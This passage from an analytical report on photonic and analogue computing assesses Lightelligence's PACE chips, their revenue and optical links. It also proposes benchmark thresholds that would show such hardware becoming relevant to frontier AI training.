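PACE searches for a good division by repeating a simple step. A list of 64 ones and zeros enters as light that is either on or off. The optics multiply the list by the matrix, and electronics compare each result with a threshold to produce a new list. The new list goes back through the optics, and this repeats until the list stops changing. Some noise is useful because it can help the search leave a poor solution, and the operators adjust the laser and amplifiers to control the noise.

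Accounts of PACE's speed differ. Dumé writes that it solves an Ising problem, a class that includes max-cut, in five nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems, but Scimex's *Computer chips that process at the speed of light* describes the 500-fold figure as a reduction in minimum latency "compared with small-scale circuits or single photonic components". Lightelligence's draft listing document, filed in Hong Kong in 2026, gives five nanoseconds as the time for one repetition. According to the document, PACE's total solving time on problems such as max-cut is more than 100 times shorter than a comparable GPU's. Liu's team also reports a gain of two orders of magnitude. The hundredfold figure is more useful because it covers the whole solution.

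The comparison still suits PACE. One pass takes 64 × 64 × 2 = 8,192 operations, which an A100 at its BF16 peak could do in 0.03 nanoseconds. According to the listing document, conventional chips take microseconds for a matrix of this size, so nearly all of that time must go to starting the program and moving data. Each repetition also depends on the one before, so the GPU cannot do them all at once. As with ACCEL, an FPGA would be a tougher comparison.

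| | PACE | Lightmatter's processor |
|---|---|---|
| Optical matrices | One, 64 × 64 | Four, 128 × 128 |
| Photonic components | More than 16,000 | About 1 million |
| Control electronics | 28-nanometre process | 12-nanometre process |
| Speed | 8.2 TOPS, calculated at 1 gigahertz | 65.5 TOPS |
| Efficiency | 2.38 TOPS/W, including the laser | About 0.8 TOPS/W |
| Precision | 7.61 bits on average | 16-bit numbers with shared scale factors |
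| Tasks | Optimisation problems | Image, language and game-playing networks |
| Comparison | Over 100 times faster than a GPU on max-cut | Accuracy close to 32-bit digital |

PACE's efficiency looks better than an A100's, but its inputs are single bits, so each operation does less work than a GPU operation on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

Lightelligence's *Nature Publishes Xizhi Technology's Optoelectronic Hybrid Computing Achievement* (2026) quotes a reviewer who praised the team for measuring the entire system, because researchers in the field often extrapolate from small demonstrations. The company chose the quotation, but the reviewer's point is fair. The speed given for Peking University's equation solver, for example, is a projection.

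### From PACE to the office door

Lightelligence launched PACE in 2021, more than three years before the *Nature* paper. At the time, Shen said the company would pilot an AI accelerator with global leaders in finance and cloud computing in 2022, according to New Electronics' *Lightelligence demos optical computing platform*. The next PACE card, PACE 2, came out in March 2025.

PACE 2 has a 128-by-128 matrix and runs at 1 gigahertz with 8-bit outputs, which gives it about 33 TOPS, a nineteenth of the A100's 8-bit peak. According to the listing document, it can run ResNet-50 and Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model. Llama 2's smallest version has about 7 billion weights, enough to fill the optical matrix more than 400,000 times. PACE 2 would have to load the matrix that many times to produce a single token, unless other hardware did part of the work.

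In July 2026, Lightelligence launched LightCube, a compact computer built around PACE 2. The company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), published under its Chinese name, Shanghai Xizhi Technology, describes LightCube as the first product to run optical computing stably over a long period in everyday use. It was first used in the door-access system at the company's offices, which hundreds of employees use. Lightelligence next plans to use it for AI inference in its own chip design. It has also signed agreements with internet companies, financial institutions and others to explore further uses, but these agreements are not deployments.

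The planned PACE 3 is more relevant to large models. It will have a 256-by-256 matrix, and Lightelligence is designing it for decoding, the stage of inference when a language model produces its answer one token at a time. By the time of the interim results, the company had received the photonic chip from the factory but had not yet tested the whole system.

Decoding is a difficult target because memory usually limits it more than arithmetic does. At PACE 2's clock speed, PACE 3 would reach about 131 TOPS. With a batch size of one and one-byte weights, it would need to read 65 terabytes of weights a second to run at full speed, about three times a Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth. Larger batches would reduce that demand, as they do for a GPU.

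### Where the revenue comes from

Lightelligence sells optical computing hardware and optical links, which carry data between chips. The figures below are in millions of yuan and come from the listing document's financial chapter and the interim results.

| Period | Optical links | Optical computing | Computing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 38.2 | 100% |
| 2024 | 47.0 | 13.2 | 22% |
| 2025 | 84.3 | 22.1 | 21% |
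| First half of 2026 | 60.7 | 19.1 | 24% |

Most computing revenue in 2023 came from development services for companies and researchers, so the fall in revenue after that year is a misleading guide to demand for the hardware. Sales of optical computing products rose from 4.6 million yuan in 2023 to 20.2 million in 2025. They reached 18.5 million in the first half of 2026, nearly seven times as much as a year earlier.

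However, the amounts are small, and not all of the revenue comes from optical chips. The 2025 figure includes a cluster sold with servers and other conventional parts, and the product range includes Gazelle, an evaluation kit with a 2-by-8 matrix. In the first half of 2026, Lightelligence spent 350 million yuan on research and development, more than four times its total revenue. Its shares rose about 380 per cent on their first day of trading in April, according to *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026). Under Hong Kong's listing rules, the company is still a "Pre-Commercial Company", meaning its revenue is below the exchange's usual requirement for specialist technology companies.

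The listing document cites an estimate by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that China's whole market for optical computing products was worth 63.7 million yuan (about 9 million US dollars) in 2025. Lightelligence's computing revenue was about a third of that. If the estimate is right, all other suppliers together sold only around 42 million yuan's worth, so the photonic chips ACCEL and Taichi cannot have had large sales that year.

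This is only a rough limit. The estimate might not count a version of ACCEL sold as a camera sensor, or income from licensing a design, and it doesn't cover Peking University's equation solver, which is electronic. But it does show that photonic processors were not replacing GPUs in large numbers by 2025. Frost & Sullivan estimates that they made up less than 0.5 per cent of China's AI inference chips.

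It expects that share to reach 20 per cent by 2040. Shen said in Yicai Global's *China's Xizhi Tech Pops in Hong Kong Trading Debut* that China was highly likely to be the first country to use optical computing on a large scale, but Lightelligence expects optical and electronic computing to coexist on a large scale only after about 2035.

### Why links are closer to use

Frost & Sullivan valued the Chinese market for optical links within tightly connected groups of AI chips at 5.7 billion yuan in 2025, about 90 times the market for optical computing. It forecasts 180.5 billion yuan for these links in 2030 and 1.5 billion for optical computing, a ratio of more than 120 to 1.

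Light is easier to use for links between chips than for arithmetic, because a link carries bits and its receiver only has to distinguish a bright pulse from a dim one. If a pulse arrives at 80 per cent of its intended brightness, the receiver can still read it correctly as a 1, but the same loss in an optical multiplier would make the answer 20 per cent too small. A link also needs no stored weights, and the chips at either end can keep running their existing software.

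Copper wires, the main alternative to optical links over short distances, lose more of the signal as distance or speed increases. Engineers are therefore moving the optical parts closer to the processors. One new design shortens the copper connection from over a metre to about ten centimetres, and another puts the optics in the same package as the processor, leaving only millimetres of copper.

When Lightelligence prepared its listing document, its links connected three clusters of about 1,000 GPUs each. In July 2026, it announced a cluster of several thousand GPUs that uses its optical switches, which can reroute light between processors and replace a failed GPU with a spare. The company's own figures, which it gives without saying whether the gain is relative, put the increase in the share of peak speed that a cluster achieves at more than 50 per cent. If the gain is relative, a cluster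 running at 30 per cent of its peak would rise to more than 45 per cent. A 1.5-fold gain across thousands of working GPUs would matter more to AI training than a thousandfold gain on a small matrix.

Lightmatter has similar priorities. In its article on the photonic processor, the company describes connecting millions of chips as the problem to solve today and optical computing as research for the future. It also warns that moving data would limit efficiency even if the arithmetic used almost no energy.

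The Peking University system behind SCMP's July 2026 "optical chip" headline belongs with these links. Zhang reports that it made distributed inference, in which several chips share the work of running a model, over 100 times faster with a ninth of the "typical" computing resources. Together, these figures would mean about 900 times as much work per unit of computing hardware.

The optical connection alone is unlikely to explain such a gain. The system's transceiver, which converts signals between electrical and optical form, carries 400 gigabits a second. The listing document treats 400-gigabit modules as the current standard in data centres, and a Rubin GPU can send data beyond its rack several times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a faster link could speed up the whole job 100-fold only if the original system spent at least 99 per cent of its time waiting for data. The researchers also used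 algorithms designed for the system, which could account for much of the improvement. A GPU cluster with good links and similar algorithms would be a more informative comparison than an unspecified typical system.

### The chips behind Chinese models

Leading Chinese developers say they trained their models on conventional digital chips. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis of the R1 reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs, according to its technical report. Training took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or eight weeks on the full cluster. Moonshot AI also used H800s to train Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion weights, on 8,192 of its own Ascend processors that year.

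The H800 also shows how much the links between GPUs matter. Nvidia designed it for China after the United States restricted exports in 2022. It kept the H100's arithmetic speed for AI but exchanged data with other GPUs less than half as fast. DeepSeek's engineers compensated by overlapping communication with computation. The United States later blocked exports of the H800 to China as well.

Even if PACE 2 cards could train a model, it would take about 60 of them to match one H800's 8-bit peak, and about 124,000 to match DeepSeek's whole cluster. By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 40 times the capacity of that cluster. Despite their weaker software, Huawei's Ascend chips are therefore a much more practical alternative than a photonic processor for a Chinese company that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips.

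The three models are too few to show how Chinese developers divide their work between Nvidia and Huawei, especially for models released in 2026. Technical reports usually describe the main training run and may leave out experiments on other hardware. A developer might also keep work on a novel chip secret for commercial or military reasons. But a frontier run would need many thousands of such chips, factories to make them and software to run them, all of which would be harder to hide than a laboratory experiment.

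### The Shanghai laboratory

China is investing in photonic computing partly because of the export controls. In June 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong University opened the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems, a joint effort with Lightelligence. *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the lab will work on chip designs, optical components, algorithms and the commercial applications needed to make the technology viable.

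The laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, called photonic computing an important route to greater computing power, but said that researchers would have to overcome fundamental scientific challenges before the chips could reach their theoretical performance. Liu's team at Lightelligence lists more specific problems, including optical loss, noise, manufacturing yield and keeping results precise over long periods. The team also says that AI software and training methods are designed for digital hardware, so better chips alone would not be enough. It expects electronic processors to keep handling control and nonlinear functions while photonic cores multiply matrices.

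## Which demonstrations would show relevance to frontier training

Lightelligence itself expects large-scale use of optical computing only after about 2035, so there will probably be many more speed records before a photonic chip trains a large model. The table lists six demonstrations, roughly in order of difficulty, that would show a chip was getting closer. No standards body has set thresholds for them, so the numbers in the table are judgements, with reasons given below.

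| Step | Demonstration | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matched benchmark | Twice the useful work per joule of the newest GPU system, at equal accuracy, in a test that outsiders run or review |
| 2 | Inference on a large transformer | At least 8 billion weights, attention included, with test scores within 1 per cent of the digital model's |
| 3 | Training from scratch | At least 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens, with the backward pass and weight updates on the hardware and a loss within 1 per cent of a digital run's |
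| 4 | Many chips training one model | 1,024 chips at least 3.6 times as fast as 256, and as fast as GPUs drawing the same power |
| 5 | Volume production | 10,000 processors a year delivered to outside customers, with yield, uptime and cost per unit of useful work disclosed |
| 6 | Adoption | The main training run of a model that takes at least 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Grok 4 run |

### A matched benchmark

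Hadia and colleagues say a fully normalised comparison needs the same workload and accuracy target, the same convention for counting operations, and energy measured over the same system boundary. They consider it an open question whether programmable wave-based devices can win such a comparison. The comparison should also account for batch size, which changed ACCEL's advantage from 3,600-fold to almost nothing. A fair test would report both the delay for a single input and the throughput at each machine's best batch size.

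Digital chips already have a test that meets most of these requirements: MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains that each training benchmark measures how long a system takes to bring a model to a set quality. In the Closed division, everyone has to use the same model. The result is a time rather than a count of operations, so a fixed mask would get no credit for connections that do no useful work. Entrants can also use low precision. MLCommons (2026) reports that entrants in its June round used several 4-bit methods, all of which had to reach the required accuracy.

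Timing the whole job also prevents a common trick. Dell's *MLPerf training introduction* points out that a larger batch can inflate throughput without shortening training. If a larger batch lets a machine process 50 per cent more examples per second, but the model needs 80 per cent more examples to reach the same quality, training takes 20 per cent longer.

A committee oversees the review of MLPerf results, and the benchmark's rules set requirements for source code so that others can replicate them. *Reproducing AMD MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) gives instructions for repeating the chipmaker AMD's runs, including one that trains an 8-billion-weight Llama model from random weights. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* also bar companies from comparing an MLPerf result with one from outside MLPerf. Companies that submit results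 may calculate performance per watt only from measured system power, not from a chip's rated power.

The digital chips that a photonic chip would have to beat keep improving. In November 2026, 1,024 Rubin GPUs completed the benchmark based on DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, in 4.14 minutes, or about 71 GPU-hours, according to NVIDIA (2026). Across the seven benchmarks, Rubin did 1.4 to 2 times as much work per GPU as the previous system. The threshold is a factor of two because a photonic chip with a smaller advantage could lose it within one product generation.

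Novel chips could already enter MLPerf, which has a category for experimental hardware. Its GPT-OSS 20B benchmark, with 21 billion weights, fits on a single machine with eight GPUs, and hardware that can only run models could enter the separate inference benchmarks. Entries aren't limited to GPUs, and Google (2026) submitted results for Ironwood, its seventh-generation AI processor. But the 24 organisations in the June round did not include Lightelligence, Lightmatter or any other company that mainly makes photonic or analogue processors. The nearest results are those two companies' measurements of complete machines in *Nature*, which are careful but not matched tests against a current GPU.

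### Running a large transformer

A chip that cannot run a large model accurately is unlikely to train one. The test must include attention because fixed masks and slow interferometer meshes cannot handle it. A model with eight billion weights is small by current standards, but it has dozens of layers through which analogue errors can build up.

The test should also include long answers. If noise changes the model's choice of token an average of once per 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer has a 63 per cent chance of differing from the digital model's answer. Many differences, such as a synonym, would be harmless, but one wrong digit can ruin a calculation or a program. Scores on mathematics and coding tests would therefore be better evidence than a sample of fluent text.

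The nearest result comes from Lumai, a British company that grew out of research at the University of Oxford. Its *A first for optical compute* (2026) reports that the Iris Nova server runs Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights in real time, far larger than the networks on most optical hardware. An optical engine does the heavy matrix arithmetic and digital processors handle control and software. Lumai gives no accuracy figures and doesn't state whether the optics handle attention. It claims energy savings of up to 90 per cent over "conventional architectures" without naming a GPU. The company is offering the server to cloud providers and research institutions for evaluation, so outsiders may be able to supply the missing numbers.

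### Training from scratch

The third threshold, training a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens, is modest for a GPU. It takes 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which one H100 at 40 per cent of its peak would finish in three and a half days. Grok 4's training run used about 4 million times as many operations. Even so, a run of this size would test whether a model trained on analogue hardware can keep improving through thousands of updates.

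The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, has to match the loss of a digital run until the end of training. AMD notes that one MLPerf language benchmark covers only an early part of training, when the model improves quickly. Noise does more harm later, when gradients are smaller. Passing that benchmark would be good evidence for step 1 but not enough for step 3.

The most complete demonstration on real photonic hardware is still the Bell Labs chip, which has 24 weights. In simulations of analogue memory, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with up to 123.6 million weights from scratch, using a device model based on measurements (*Making Analog Training Scale*). The loss fell with model size almost as quickly as in digital training, in proportion to N^−0.231 rather than N^−0.238, where N is the number of weights. This is encouraging because earlier analogue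 methods failed to train even their small models properly.

The analogue models were still worse at every size. In one comparison, the analogue model's loss was 4.87 and the digital model's was 4.55. A digital model with a quarter fewer weights would have matched the analogue one, judging by the trend across the digital models. The researchers increased the training text along with model size, so training this smaller model would take only about 57 per cent of the computing. An analogue machine with this gap would have to do each operation for little more than half the cost to break even. A loss only 1 per cent higher would waste about 8 per cent of the computing by the same trend, which a cheaper machine could easily make up for.

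Splitting the work between analogue and digital circuits also limits the speedup. The simulated arrays do the forward pass and carry the error backwards, but digital circuits calculate the weight gradients. These three jobs take the same amount of arithmetic, so by Amdahl's law the arrays could speed up the total arithmetic at most threefold. Wu and colleagues assume 16-bit converters at the arrays' inputs and 9-bit converters at their outputs, but do not model the converters' energy use. A 16-bit converter could use 256 times as much power as an 8-bit one. The researchers present their result as evidence that such training can work, not that it would be efficient.

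A hybrid machine should still count for step 3 if the measurement includes its digital parts, because AI developers don't care whether light or current does all the computation.

### From one chip to a training cluster

Frontier training also needs many processors to work on one model without waiting for each other. NVIDIA reports more than 97 per cent scaling efficiency when going from 256 to 1,024 Rubin GPUs, which means that four times as many GPUs trained the model more than 3.88 times as fast. The threshold of a 3.6-fold speedup corresponds to 90 per cent efficiency. Small losses compound as clusters grow. Five fourfold increases would take a cluster from 256 chips to about 262,000. If each increase were 97 per cent efficient, the final cluster would keep 86 per cent of its ideal speed, compared with 59 per cent if each were 90 per cent efficient and 17 per cent if each were 70 per cent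 efficient.

Slow processors have an unfair advantage in this test because they give the network more time to deliver data, which is why the cluster must also match GPUs that draw the same power. The on-hardware training experiments used single optical or analogue processors, so they provide no evidence on this step. Lightelligence's optical links connect thousands of GPUs, not optical or analogue processors.

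Production adds problems that a laboratory can avoid by choosing its best chip. PACE has more than 16,000 photonic components. If each had a 99.99 per cent chance of working and the chip needed all of them, only about 20 per cent of chips would work. Spare components and calibration can raise that share, but they take up area and time.

A low purchase price can also be misleading. Suppose a photonic processor costs half as much as a GPU with the same peak speed. The GPU runs at 40 per cent of its peak and is available 95 per cent of the time, while the photonic processor runs at 20 per cent of its peak and is available 80 per cent of the time. The GPU then delivers 0.38 of its peak on average and the photonic processor 0.16, so the photonic processor costs 19 per cent more for the same work, before electricity and repairs.

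Ten thousand processors is a low threshold compared with the 72,000 GPUs that Nvidia reportedly ships in Rubin racks every month. Companies often keep their yields secret, so a public rental price would be a reasonable substitute. Customers could then calculate the cost per unit of work in a completed run without knowing anything about the factory. MLCommons has a suitable category, "Available", for systems whose parts customers can buy or rent in the cloud. Lightelligence comes closest among the Chinese photonic companies, with small sales of computing products.

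Adoption by an AI developer comes last because it tests everything at once, including software and the supplier's ability to deliver. A developer that picks the wrong hardware can lose months. But a Chinese developer might use a photonic chip because of a subsidy, or because export controls left it without enough GPUs, which would show that the chip was usable but not necessarily better. A second major training run on the same hardware would be more convincing. So far, conventional digital chips such as Nvidia's H800 and Huawei's Ascend have passed this kind of test for Chinese models, but no photonic, analogue memory or quantum chip is known to have done so.

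### Weak signals

Some facts make a chip sound close to replacing GPUs even though they would be just as true of a chip that never will.

| Signal | Why it is weak | What would be stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Publication in *Nature* or *Science* | Reviewers assess the claim in the paper, which may concern a three-category vision task | Another laboratory repeats the test on a standard task |
| High TOPS/W | The result depends on what counts as an operation and which parts count as drawing power | Joules per finished task, measured for the whole machine |
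| Millions of neurons | An optical neuron is closer to one digital weight, and it may be fixed | The number of independent weights and the time needed to change them |
| High accuracy on a few ImageNet categories | With three categories, a third of guesses are right | Accuracy on all 1,000 categories, or on a language model's full set of tests |
| "Mass production" | A factory's capacity is not its output, and its output is not its sales | Working chips delivered, and repeat orders |

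Publication in a leading journal is good evidence that an experiment is interesting and competently done. ACCEL, Taichi, LightGen and Xue's training system all appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, but none of them trains large models.

TOPS/W figures share a unit but don't always measure the same thing. Zhu and colleagues note that published photonic values span orders of magnitude, mainly because researchers choose different tasks and precisions and don't consistently include lasers, converters and control circuits. Hadia's group lists ACCEL at 74,800 TOPS/W and the A100 at 0.78, a ratio of about 96,000. That ratio matches neither ACCEL's measured energy advantage, which was 4.2 million-fold with one image at a time, nor its advantage with large batches, which was probably hundreds to thousands of times.

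A comparison designed to be fair can still hold the wrong thing constant for a buyer. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) compares digital and analogue designs with arrays of the same size, 32 by 32, and finds that photonics has higher throughput despite its converters. This is useful for studying architectures, but a buyer would hold the budget or the power supply constant and see which machine finished more work.

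MLPerf used to include an image recognition benchmark that required 75.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. ACCEL's 82.0 per cent and Taichi's 87.7 per cent are higher, but they come from easier tests with far fewer categories, three for ACCEL and 100 for Taichi.

### Routes that skip steps

A chip that only runs inference could still affect frontier training by freeing GPUs. Suppose a developer uses 60 of every 100 GPUs for inference and 40 for training. If optical chips handled half of the inference, 30 GPUs could move to training, increasing training capacity by 75 per cent. This route avoids steps 3 and 4, but the chips would still have to be accurate, economical and available in large numbers.

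These chips might not have to handle all of inference. A model first processes the prompt, in a stage called prefill, and then generates its answer, in a stage called decoding. Lumai aims its server at prefill, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth. Developers increasingly run the two stages on different hardware, so a chip that is good at only one could still be useful. If prefill were a third of the inference in the example above, moving all of it to such chips would free 20 GPUs and increase training capacity by half.

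*Physical Foundation Models* (2026) goes further and proposes analogue hardware built to run one particular model. Its reasoning is that much inference hardware doesn't need to be programmable, because one large model can do many tasks without retraining. Giving up programmability could save a lot of energy and space. The risk is that developers replace their models often, and a fixed chip, unlike a GPU, can't load the new one. Fixed hardware would make most sense for a model that people kept using for years after better ones appeared.

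Inference is also becoming part of training. The November MLPerf round included reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, software scores them and training makes the better ones more likely. Generating the answers is inference, so a fast inference chip could speed up that stage. But the weights change during training, and the answers have to come from nearly the same model as the one being trained. The chip would therefore have to reload the weights regularly, which a chip built around fixed weights could not do.

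For optical links, which are already in use, the best evidence would be the difference in training time when only the links are changed. The possible gain depends on how good the existing network is. In Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 test, going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs reduced efficiency by less than 3 per cent, so better links could have recovered little from that expansion. A cluster with slower links, or a far larger one, has more to gain.

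The last route is to change the training method to suit the hardware. Analogue memory has trouble with small updates, so Wu's group keeps a digital record of the changes that are still too small to write. If the smallest change a device can make is 0.01 and each step requires a change of 0.003, the record grows to 0.003, 0.006, 0.009 and then 0.012. The controller then sends one pulse to the device and carries the remaining 0.002 forward. However, the record needs an entry for every weight, which adds digital data to a system meant to reduce data movement. At 2 bytes per entry, a trillion weights would need 2 terabytes of digital memory.

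The group keeps the gradient calculation digital for a related reason. Different training examples often push a weight in opposite directions, and only the small difference between them matters. If one example contributes +10.0 and another −9.9, the correct total is 0.1. A circuit that rounds to the nearest 0.5 would record +10 and −10, giving an update of zero. *Fully analog end-to-end online training with real-time adaptibility on integrated photonic platform* (2025) instead looks for training methods that tolerate noise and differences between devices, so that learning can stay in the analogue hardware.

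Other researchers avoid changing most of the weights. The photonic accelerator in *Opto-ViT-v2* (2026) cannot feasibly update all its weights because its optical parts take too long to retune, its memory is limited and its arithmetic is noisy. It therefore runs the original weights unchanged in optics and trains a small addition in electronics. In a common version of this method, two thin matrices adjust each large one. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, two matrices 16 numbers wide contain 131,072 trainable weights in total, or 0.8 per cent of the layer's 16.8 million. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) also adapts existing language models to analogue chips without retraining the whole model.

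Such methods could make analogue chips useful for customising models, but they start from an already trained model, so they don't replace the frontier run. MLPerf has a benchmark for this kind of training, which uses a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights. A good result on it would be much stronger evidence of an analogue chip's usefulness than a high TOPS/W rating.

### One headline from start to finish

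SCMP's December 2025 headline about LightGen called the chip 100 times faster than "Nvidia's market leader", which was in fact an A100.

LightGen partly completes step 1, because its designers measured the whole process. But they ran the test themselves, against an old GPU and much more general digital models. A better test would compare LightGen with a small digital generator trained only on the kinds of picture LightGen makes and running on a Rubin GPU, and would report results for single pictures and for large batches.

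Image quality could be judged with one of the two scores used in MLPerf's former image-generation benchmark. FID compares a large set of generated pictures with real ones, so a generator that keeps producing near-identical pictures scores badly. CLIP measures how well a picture fits its written description. LightGen's reported tasks don't involve written prompts, so FID would be the fairer choice. If LightGen matched the small generator's FID and used less than half the energy, counting its light source, modulator and camera, it would pass step 1 for that task.

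LightGen would then stop at step 2. It is not a transformer, its two million optical neurons are far short of 8 billion weights, and a training step could not update its fixed metasurfaces. Because it is a university prototype, questions about clusters, sales and adoption are premature. None of the indirect routes fits it well either, since it does not run language models or connect GPUs, though it might free a few GPUs by generating simple pictures in their place.

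A headline supported by this evidence would be "Optical chip makes certain pictures 100 times faster than a 2020 Nvidia GPU running a more general program".
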